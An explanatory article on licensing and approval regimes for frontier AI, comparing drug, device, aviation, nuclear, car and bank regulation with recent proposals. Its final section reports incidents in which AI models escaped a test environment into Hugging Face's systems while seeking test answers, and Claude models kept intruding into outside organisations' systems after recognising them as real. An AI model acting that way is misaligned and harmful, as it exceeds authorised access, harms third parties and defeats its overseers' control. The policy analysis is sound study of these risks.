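# Conditions on entry to the AI market: risk tiers, developer governance and government approval

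## What an entry condition is, and how older industries use one

An entry condition is a requirement that a firm must meet before it may sell or release a product, or operate at all. Governments set such conditions for medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and banks. For about a decade, lawyers, legislators and AI companies have argued over whether to set them for artificial intelligence. A government can attach a condition to an AI model, to an AI system, or to the company behind them. A model is a large set of numerical parameters that a developer has fitted to data. A system is a product built around one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

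The European Union has chosen to treat some AI systems much as it treats machinery, with checks before sale, while in China and the United States officials take part more directly in decisions about particular releases. Most proposals borrow from the rules of an older industry, often loosely. Someone who calls for "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, may mean clinical trials, a power of recall, or a government office that can refuse approval. The older regimes differ on all of these points.

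### The choices behind an entry condition

The designers of an entry condition must decide whether the authority will judge a product, a firm or an activity. A drug regulator judges a medicine for a particular illness. A bank regulator judges the firm that wants to take deposits. A nuclear regulator judges an activity, such as one operator running one plant on one site. Most regimes mix these. For example, a drug application can fail because of problems at the factory where the drug is made.

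A government must also decide when to require a licence. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided the making of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability) into three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it. Any of these stages could require a licence. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. A government could also issue a single licence at the start, or require one only for deployment but make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. Smith considered stages before deployment because a foreign state could steal a powerful model from a badly secured data centre before any rule about sale applied. A developer may also use a finished model inside the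 company for months before selling it, and a licence required only for sale would not cover that period.

The maker, an outside body or a public authority can judge whether a product meets an entry condition. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product complies, and the authority checks only afterwards. Conformity assessment is a broader term for any check before sale, by the maker or an outsider, that a product meets legal requirements. In the EU the outsider is often a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has designated for the work. Approval regulation is stricter. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as requiring both a minimum of experiments by the applicant and a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. That definition excludes a permit that anyone can get by filling in a form, and a compulsory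 test if nobody has the power to refuse the product because of the result.

The burden of proof matters because it determines what happens when nobody knows whether a product is safe. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists, among the grounds for refusing a drug, that there is too little information to determine whether it is safe, so a lack of evidence counts against the applicant. Under self-certification, the product is already on sale and the regulator has to find the fault. Under liability law, the question is not examined until someone has suffered harm and sues. The default when officials do nothing also matters. Under the American drug law of 1938, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected; since 1962, the agency has had to approve a drug before it can be sold.

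A maker's duties rarely end when its product enters the market. Post-market monitoring is the duty to watch a product after sale, report incidents and correct or withdraw it. A regime also needs a rule for changes, because a product that its maker alters every month may soon differ greatly from the one the authority examined.

A risk tier is a legal class of products or firms with its own duties, which are heavier where the possible harm is greater. Under American device law, for example, an elastic bandage belongs to the lowest class and is sold without any review by the regulator, while a pacemaker belongs to the highest and needs full approval. General-purpose AI models have no such obvious signs of danger, so legislators have often fallen back on a compute threshold. This is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), above which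 a rule applies.

Governance capability is a firm's demonstrated ability to find, control and report the risks of its products, through staff, procedures, records and lines of authority. If a patient complains of a discoloured tablet, a company with this ability can trace it to a batch, machine and shift, and has written procedures specifying which manager may stop shipments the same day. A competitor might make chemically identical tablets but be unable to do any of this. Regulators usually look for this ability in a quality management system, the written procedures and responsibilities a firm uses to control design, testing, changes and complaints.

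### Medicines

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it is in effect. The FDA divides the approval process into twelve steps. The drug's developer, which the agency calls the sponsor, tests the compound in animals and then files an investigational new drug application describing how it plans to test the drug in people. This application is itself an entry condition, and it comes well before any sale. Phase 1 trials follow, typically with 20 to 80 people, then Phase 2 with a few dozen to about 300, then Phase 3 with several hundred to about 3,000. The early trials are mainly for finding safe doses and side effects, and the later ones for establishing whether the drug works. Each phase exposes more people to the drug than the last, based on what the sponsor has already learned.

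The sponsor then submits a new drug application. The statute requires it to include full reports of the investigations into safety and effectiveness, a list of components, the composition, samples if the agency wants them, the proposed labelling, and a full description of the methods, facilities and controls for manufacture. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, physicians, chemists, statisticians, microbiologists and pharmacologists each write an evaluation. For a difficult drug, the agency may also ask an advisory committee of outside experts, whose advice it usually follows. The U.S. Code gives the agency 180 days from filing to act, or longer if both sides agree. The reviewers either approve the drug or send a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The sponsor can then correct them, ask for a hearing or withdraw.

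The agency's reviewers rely on data that the sponsor pays for and submits, since the agency does not run the trials itself. To guard against false data, investigators visit trial sites and compare the forms that doctors sent to the sponsor with the underlying medical records. The FDA has reported 300 to 400 of these visits a year, with about 3 per cent ending in the most serious category of finding. Inspectors also visit the factory before approval, because the firm has to show that the drug it will sell is the drug it tested. A firm that made small batches well for its trials may lose a supplier or produce something chemically different when it scales up. Poor manufacturing can delay or prevent approval even when the clinical results are good.

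In drug approval, "safe" means that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks. The law also requires substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which for decades the FDA generally read as two convincing trials. Congress gave the agency the power in 1997 to accept one trial with confirming evidence, and Prasad and Makary (2026), writing as leaders of the agency in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, made one trial the default. Under the draft guidance that followed in July, a sponsor with one trial would generally have to show either that the trial is highly persuasive or that the confirming evidence is strong, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued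 the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that one was already the most common number of studies per approval from 2017. FDA (2026) also proposed a pilot in which sponsors would work with academic medical centres or contract research firms to reach the first human trial sooner. Because the amount of proof required has changed a good deal, anyone who proposes drug-style approval for AI has to say which version of it they mean.

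For serious illnesses without a good treatment, the agency can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory sign that probably predicts benefit. It approved the cancer drug Gleevec this way on the basis of three large Phase 2 studies. It also approved most HIV drugs this way, using lower virus levels in the blood as the surrogate for longer life. The sponsor must continue its studies after launch, and the agency can withdraw the approval if they do not confirm the benefit. The agency can withdraw ordinary approval too. A 1973 Supreme Court opinion describes its duty under the 1962 amendments to refuse an application, and to withdraw any earlier approval, where substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking.

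### Medical devices

The same agency regulates devices differently, and its device rules are the clearest working example of risk tiers. Congress set up three classes in 1976. Class I devices, such as bandages and tongue depressors, need only general controls, which require the maker to register, label the product properly, follow manufacturing rules and report injuries. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet special controls that the agency writes for each type, such as a performance standard or a particular bench test. Class III covers devices that support life or carry a serious risk that those controls cannot contain.

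Most Class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute. At least 90 days before sale, the maker notifies the agency and argues that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker can therefore rely on comparison instead of proving from scratch that the device is safe, and the predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device.

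A new kind of device has no predicate, so by default it would fall into Class III, however harmless it was. The De Novo procedure offers another route. If the maker shows that general or special controls are enough to manage the risk, the agency admits the device and creates a new Class I or Class II category, which sets the rules for later products of the same kind and which competitors can use as a predicate. IDx-DR, a diagnostic program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician to interpret the image, entered by this route in 2018.

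Class III devices generally need premarket approval. As with drug approval, the maker must supply valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the agency normally inspects the factory before it decides. The agency does not normally inspect before clearing a 510(k). Governance duties apply more widely than inspection before sale, because most device makers, including many in the lower tiers, must run a quality management system. Since February 2026, the American rules for these systems have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485.

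### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design separately from its manufacture. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes type certification as approval of the design of the aircraft and all its component parts, and production certification as approval to manufacture duplicates of that design.

For a type certificate, the manufacturer and the FAA first settle the certification basis, the list of airworthiness rules that the design must meet. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The two sides then agree how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, whether by calculation, by breaking a wing on a test rig or by flying a prototype. The manufacturer does this work and submits the results. FAA engineers and test pilots check part of it themselves. For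 much of the rest, the FAA relies on employees of the manufacturer it has authorised to make findings on its behalf. People have long disputed how independent this arrangement is.

To mass-produce an aircraft, a manufacturer needs a production certificate as well as a type certificate. It must show the FAA a working quality system, describe its organisation and say who is responsible for quality. The system must include procedures for controlling design data, suppliers, manufacturing processes, inspections and defective parts, along with internal audits and a way of learning from failures in service. Each aircraft produced then needs its own airworthiness certificate. If a danger appears later, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive requiring owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of the type. The manufacturer must also get approval for any major change to the design.

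The split rests on the assumption that aircraft of one type are copies, so that a good design and a disciplined factory together make a safe aeroplane. Copies of an AI model are exact, so there is little need for that kind of factory control. The equivalent for AI is probably control over changes, since developers revise a model, and the software around it, long after the first release.

### Nuclear reactors

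As Mark and Scher note, an American reactor developer needs both a construction permit and an operating licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the traditional two-step procedure, the applicant files a preliminary safety analysis with its request for the construction permit, describing the site, the design and the accidents that the plant must withstand. As construction advances, the applicant files a final analysis, and the commission decides whether to let the plant run. A newer procedure combines both steps in one licence, with a check before fuel loading that the builder has met the agreed criteria. The safety analysis closely resembles what British regulators and many AI researchers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

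Nuclear licensing examines the applicant more closely than any other product regime among the six. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes an applicant's technical and financial qualifications part of the licensing decision. The company describes its organisation and the training and experience of its staff. It must also give reasonable assurance that it can fund construction of the plant and, unless it is a regulated utility, cover the first years of operation. The worry is that an operator short of money will put off maintenance.

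The commission also requires a quality assurance programme that covers everything important to safety, from design and purchasing to testing and records. Under one of its criteria, the people who check quality must have enough authority and independence from cost and schedule to raise problems and see them resolved. After entry, NRC inspectors work permanently at each operating plant, and the people at the controls hold personal licences. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. As a result, much of the procedure has been changing.

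### Cars

Two rich jurisdictions regulate cars in opposite ways. Under a 1966 US statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and the manufacturer puts a permanent label on each car certifying that it meets them. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. It buys some new cars from dealers, has laboratories test them, investigates complaints and can order a recall. For exhaust emissions, however, the manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it sells a model.

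In the European Union, a car manufacturer takes a representative vehicle to the approval authority of a member state. A testing organisation designated by the authority, called a technical service, carries out or witnesses the tests. The authority also checks whether the manufacturer's factory controls will keep later cars identical to the sample, a requirement known as conformity of production. If the vehicle and the controls pass, the authority grants a type approval, which allows the model to be sold in every member state, and the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity with each car. Authorities continue to check production and test cars already on the market.

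Automation has put some strain on the American system of self-certification. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt 2017) quotes press reports suggesting, when NHTSA published guidance for self-driving cars in 2016, that the agency might ask Congress for power to approve technology before it went on the road, for the first time in its history. Self-certification works best where a standard already defines good performance precisely, as it does for brakes or seat belts, because without a standard the manufacturer has nothing specific to certify.

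### Banks

Before a bank opens, regulators examine its business plan, capital and management, and hardly look at its products. People who want to open a national bank in the United States apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for a charter, and usually to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for deposit insurance. They submit a business plan with financial projections, show where the capital will come from, and name the directors and senior managers, whose records the regulators investigate. The OCC assesses whether the management is competent for the proposed business, whether the capital is sufficient, and whether the bank can reasonably expect to become profitable and stay sound. The FDIC must also, by statute, consider the management's general character and fitness. If the application succeeds, the organisers first receive preliminary approval with conditions.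 They then raise the capital, hire staff and install their systems, and examiners visit before the bank opens.

The European Central Bank asks similar questions about the people who run the banks it supervises. It considers their experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and available time, and whether the board as a group has the right mix of knowledge.

Once the bank is open, it can make loans and launch many new products without separate approval for each. Examiners return regularly to rate its management, capital and assets, and can restrict the business or remove an officer. The reasoning is that a bank's products change constantly and the danger comes from how the whole institution handles risk. People who would rather license AI developers than AI models reason similarly.

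### The six regimes compared

In almost all these regimes, the applicant produces the evidence and an official examines it. They differ more in how early an official examines the firm itself. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers, reactor operators, European car makers, banks and makers of the riskiest devices must pass a review of their organisation before they enter the market, while American car makers and most other device makers face that review only once they are selling.

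| Industry | Object of judgement | Who judges | Evidence | Demands on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | One drug for a stated use, with its manufacture | FDA | Animal tests, three phases of human trials, factory inspection | Good manufacturing practice; honest trial records; reports of harm after sale |
| Medical devices (US) | One device, in one of three risk classes | FDA; for most Class I devices the maker alone | Class II: usually comparison with a predicate. Class III: usually clinical studies | Quality management system for most makers; inspection before entry mainly in Class III |
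| Aircraft (US) | The design, then the factory, then each aircraft | FAA, partly through authorised employees of the manufacturer | Calculations, ground tests, flight tests | Quality system, supplier control and named responsibility for a production certificate |
| Nuclear reactors (US) | Construction and operation of one plant by one operator | NRC | Safety analysis of site, design and possible accidents | Technical and financial qualification; quality assurance staff independent of cost and schedule |
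| Cars (US safety rules) | Compliance of the vehicle with standards | The manufacturer; NHTSA after sale | The manufacturer's own tests and analysis | Little before sale; recalls and defect reports afterwards |
| Cars (EU) | A vehicle type | National approval authority, with a technical service | Tests of a representative vehicle | Factory controls that keep production true to the sample |
| Banks (US) | The firm and its managers | Comptroller of the Currency; deposit insurer | Business plan, capital, personal records of managers | Competent and fit management, enough capital, risk controls; regular examination |

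### The idea in AI, to 2023

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, applied the drug model to software in a short essay, *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016). He proposed an agency that could keep especially complex algorithms for dangerous applications off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. A law review article with the same title developed the idea the following year. It started from the premise that machine-learning programs fail in ways their makers do not foresee and cannot explain afterwards. When IBM's Watson computer answered "Toronto" to a quiz clue about US cities, its engineers could offer several explanations but could not say which was right.

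Tutt gave three reasons why such programs need an expert regulator more than most products do: buyers cannot judge them, victims cannot easily trace a harm to a responsible person, and some failures could be grave. He argued that courts acting after the event would be too slow. Existing agencies, each covering part of the subject, would treat the same algorithm differently, since one program might one day both drive a car and fly an aircraft.

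The regime would have exempted most software and scrutinised only the more opaque and dangerous types. Tutt sketched a five-step scale that ran from Type 0, a fixed set of instructions, through Type 2, a "black box" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, to Type 4, a program that can improve itself recursively. The scale no longer sorts programs well, because every large language model is at least a Type 2, and ordinary chatbots can now pass for human in conversation, which is the threshold for Type 3. It did establish the idea that a program's tier should depend on its properties as well as its use.

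The approvals could carry conditions. A driving program might be cleared for motorways only, and a firm that marketed it for city streets would face penalties, much as a drug company does for promoting an unapproved use. Tutt also offered sample standards. One would require a self-driving car to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the rate for American traffic in 2012. If fatal accidents occur at random at a rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). At the 2012 rate, that chance falls to 5 per cent after about 265 million miles, so even a car with no fatal accidents would have to drive that far to qualify.

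Tutt used history to argue that such an agency was politically possible. Congress passed the first federal food and drug law in 1906 after scandals over adulterated products, but the law still let anyone sell most medicines. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The 1938 act then introduced review before sale. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. An FDA delay had kept it off the American market, but the disaster still led to strict rules for clinical trials. Tutt concluded that the government should act on algorithms before they cause deaths. The history is good evidence of how regulators acquire their powers, but weaker evidence that review before sale would work for algorithms,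 because in 1937 a simple and well-understood toxicity test would have caught the danger.

The proposal remained mostly academic until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On 16 May 2023, a Senate judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley questioned OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, and IBM's Christina Montgomery. PBS's *Watch live* (2023) reported that Altman proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could take the licence away.

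According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but a threshold based on capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents, would be more accurate. Altman wanted to exempt smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, and told the senators that the scheme was meant for future systems, not the models of the day.

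Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment, because if a product is going to a hundred million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The developer would present a safety case to qualified outside reviewers and explain why the benefits outweighed the harms, and a monitoring agency could recall products. Senator Lindsey Graham preferred to compare AI with nuclear power. He said that nobody can simply decide to build a power plant, and that a licence an agency can revoke gives a company a strong reason to behave. Montgomery did not support creating a new agency. IBM wanted lawmakers to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators, with stricter rules for riskier uses, though Montgomery conceded that some tools might need a licence. Senator Chris Coons replied that the existing regulators lacked both money and legal powers.

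Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cope with so vast a technology. She also doubted IBM's alternative, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Older regulators rarely faced that difficulty, since they could judge a drug or device for its intended use.

In September Senator Blumenthal's office published a framework for a law that he and Senator Hawley had drafted. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body and seek a licence. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules. The licence would depend on whether the developer maintained programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework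 sets no standard that the model itself must meet. Altman and Marcus had talked mainly about examining products, and there was much talk of the FDA at the hearing, but the senators' licence was closer to a bank charter. Congress had not enacted the framework when Hawley and Blumenthal returned with a bill two years later. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme or pay a million dollars for each day of deployment without clearance.

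## The case for government approval of each frontier model

Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2025 bill focuses on the model, whereas their 2023 framework would have licensed the developer. People who want the state to test models, and to block release if the results are bad, argue mainly that the harm may be irreversible. A carmaker can recall a faulty car after the first few accidents, but withdrawing a model would not contain an engineered virus it had already helped someone spread. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model at all, because other people already have copies of its trained parameters. Supporters conclude that the developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, and that a public authority must judge the evidence.

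They also distrust the developer's incentives. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that sets out a detailed approval regime for frontier models, argues that competing developers spend too little on safety because they collect the rewards of a powerful model while any harm falls on everyone. A veto changes this calculation because, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, a firm tests more when the regulator demands stronger evidence than the firm would have wanted for itself. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable one has reason to behave well toward officials who will soon judge its next application. AI developers would probably face the same pressure, since they release new models every few months.

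If one model in a thousand would lead to a disaster costing a trillion dollars, and a review would catch half of those models, the review would save 500 million dollars per model on average. It is worthwhile only if the delay, tests and mistaken refusals cost less than that. Supporters give high estimates of the chance or size of a disaster. Opponents tend to doubt that a review would catch half of the dangerous models, or think that delay costs far more.

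In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out an early and influential version of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences.

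### Anthropic's proposal

The best-known recent version of this proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, called for binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would undergo technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that fell short.

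Amodei had previously asked mainly for transparency, and he explains the change in the essay. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have required the wrong things. Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary rules. Amodei writes that with a fixed list, requirements that matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing. The company therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as the essay, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview later found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei took this as proof that the risks had arrived. The finding supports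 that conclusion for cyberattacks, but for biological weapons and loss of control he predicts only that serious risks may follow soon, so the old worry about writing rules too early still partly applies to them.

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, turns the idea into provisions for a law. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The compute threshold is therefore low by current standards, and much of the protection for smaller firms comes from the financial thresholds. The framework would have an agency review the criteria at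 least once a year, and it foresees a threshold based on capabilities if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

The rules would address four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A covered developer would test its models for each risk. It would publish a safety framework describing how it evaluates risks and decides on releases, and identifying the responsible officer. It would also publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and test results, with any release that was materially more capable than earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. Every six months, it would publish a risk report on the danger remaining after safeguards. It would report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days.

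Anthropic does not think self-assessment is enough. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A public agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

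For the power to block a model, Anthropic offers options instead of a single design. In the main one, the agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

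Remedies would include fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to prevent political abuse. Congress could require the agency to sue instead of imposing remedies itself, with temporary orders available when catastrophe is imminent. It could allow the agency to act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The agency would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard, and a developer could challenge a remedy through a fast court procedure.

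The framework is milder than the essay's comparison with aircraft suggests. A developer that had met its paperwork duties could release a model without anybody's agreement, and the agency would have to find a violation to stop it. The outside evaluator reviews the latest six-monthly risk report, so a model could be on sale for months before the review that covered it. This is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. Under the option that bars the agency from acting on its own assessment, it could do nothing if government scientists found a danger that both the company and the evaluator had missed.

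Even so, Anthropic went further than its main competitor, OpenAI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, and that the evaluator in that proposal cannot block a deployment.

### The Senate bill and the think tanks

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would assign the testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. The bill's compute threshold is ten times Anthropic's, but the bill has no revenue or spending test, so it would cover a small company that trained a model above the threshold. Developers would hand over whatever the department asked for, including source code, training data and the model's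 parameters. The tests would include classified evaluations and attempts to defeat the model's safeguards with techniques at least as strong as those real attackers use. Releasing an open-weight model would count as deployment.

The bill's list of dangers is also much longer than Anthropic's. It includes loss of control, weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and "scheming behavior" such as hiding capabilities from human operators, but also serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. No laboratory test could determine whether a model will erode the labour market, because that depends on what thousands of employers do with it.

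According to Legisletter, the daily fines would punish developers that failed to take part or to supply the materials, but developers would not need to pass the tests to deploy a model. The bill would therefore make testing compulsory without giving the government a veto. It defers the question of a veto to a plan for a permanent system, which the department would send Congress within 360 days. The plan would include recommendations on standards or licensing, and options for nationalisation in extreme cases. The programme would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

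*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published in August 2026 by the centre-left think tank Third Way, argued that a frontier model that fails a government review should stay off the market, and set eight criteria for the review. The review should be mandatory for every developer that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, and should answer directly whether the model is safe to release. Evaluation should continue throughout development and after launch. Release should come in tiers, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting the model first. Decisions should be time-limited and reversible where possible, as transparent as practicable, and light enough not to deter responsible competitors. Officials should also consult the intelligence agencies, whose classified information may bear on the decision. Using that information will sometimes conflict with transparency,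 because a company whose model is blocked on secret evidence cannot easily contest the decision.

Sexton sees two possible reviewers. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. It could easily use classified information, but it might act slowly, and the White House could interfere with it. The other is a set of independent verification organisations, private assessors licensed by the government. They would be less exposed to politics, but the companies they assessed would pay them. Sexton objects that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that relies on such assessors, never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Sexton answers the objection that mandatory review would give the government a veto by arguing that the White House already has one in practice, since it used an export control order in June to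 suspend an Anthropic model.

Two other groups would give the government a narrower power to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would have the government set minimum standards and examine every covered developer. The government would also have an emergency power to act on imminent threats that the standards do not cover, subject to prompt court review. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and congressional override.

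### One model from training to release

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron, which will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and Congress has adopted the scheme in *Certified Safe*. The company first applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts how Heron's abilities will grow during training, and lets the regulator verify the agreed safety and security measures. The regulator monitors the training. If Heron can already do at the halfway point what the company expected only at the end, the regulator has reason to look more closely.

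During training, the company and the regulator also write a certification basis, a list of requirements like the one they would write for a new aircraft, and the company plans experiments to show that Heron meets each one. One requirement might be that people without biological training get no closer to making a pathogen with Heron's help than with a search engine. The company could propose a trial in which two groups of volunteers attempt harmless substitute tasks, one with Heron and one without. Before the trial, the regulator would decide how large a difference between the groups counted as failure.

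After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If Heron meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that lists the legal conditions of use. The card might let customers use Heron through the company's servers, with filters running, but forbid the company from publishing the model's parameters. If Heron fails, the company can add safeguards and repeat the experiments, or keep the model off the market. After launch, the company must maintain the safety and security measures that came with the card.

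Heron would be easier to bring to market under two other proposals. Under the Senate bill, the company would give Heron's parameters to the Department of Energy and could then release the model even if the tests went badly. Under Anthropic's framework, the company would not need permission to train Heron. It would test the model, publish a system card at launch and give the evaluator access to its models. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could go to court.

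*Certified Safe* cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, with two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024, as a reason to copy the FAA. That figure excludes the 346 people who died abroad in 2018 and 2019 in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The report does concede that nobody has a complete list of the right requirements for models, that tests cannot yet reliably show that a model meets such requirements, and that a company might use an uncertified model internally without the regulator noticing.

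### Before training, before internal use or before release

Because of that last weakness, it matters when the state decides. Belfield's scheme starts before training and grows stricter as models become more capable. At first, companies only have to notify the government of a large training run. Later they submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, and eventually they may need prior approval, as some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches do. Meanwhile, the government would tighten security requirements and audit data centres for secret training runs. An auditor could send coded queries to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Finally, the regulator could demand more tests or safeguards before a model is released. A company that refused to cooperate would lose the right to accumulate advanced chips.

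The argument for deciding this early is the danger of theft, which Smith also raised. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet had security good enough to stop organised cybercriminals or disloyal insiders, let alone foreign states. But before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can judge the company's security and plans but must rely on forecasts of the model's abilities. A training permit is therefore closer to a judgement of the developer than to approval of a product.

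*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers separate approval requirements for publishing a model's parameters and for offering access through the developer's servers. The two deserve different treatment because a company can quickly shut off access to its servers but cannot take back parameters once they are published.

Developers use models internally between training and release, and the events of 2026 made this stage much harder to ignore. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced or switched off, and the models were trying to find the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.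 The main driver of the intrusion was a more capable, unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later said this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations. The incidents happened during testing before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that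 its target was real but reasoned itself out of it. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's case is stronger evidence than Anthropic's that release is too late for the only check, because a check at release would never have covered a prototype that the company did not plan to release. Anthropic's cases resulted more from a badly configured test environment, which approving or rejecting the model would not have fixed. At both companies, the accidents happened during tests of dangerous capabilities, which an approval regime would require. A law that requires more of these tests also needs to set security conditions for them. Requiring approval before internal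 use would not remove the problem, since someone must run the model to test it.

Helen Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, proposes regular examination instead of an earlier approval requirement. Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, would run the tests that now precede a public release about every quarter on the best model inside each company. In the longer run, Toner suggests borrowing from banking, where teams of examiners work inside the largest banks. Regular examination suits internal models better than a single approval because developers can change them continuously without ever producing a finished version. It would also give outsiders some view of what exists. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*,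 note that models used to automate AI research inside companies face little outside oversight, and they want developers to disclose the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

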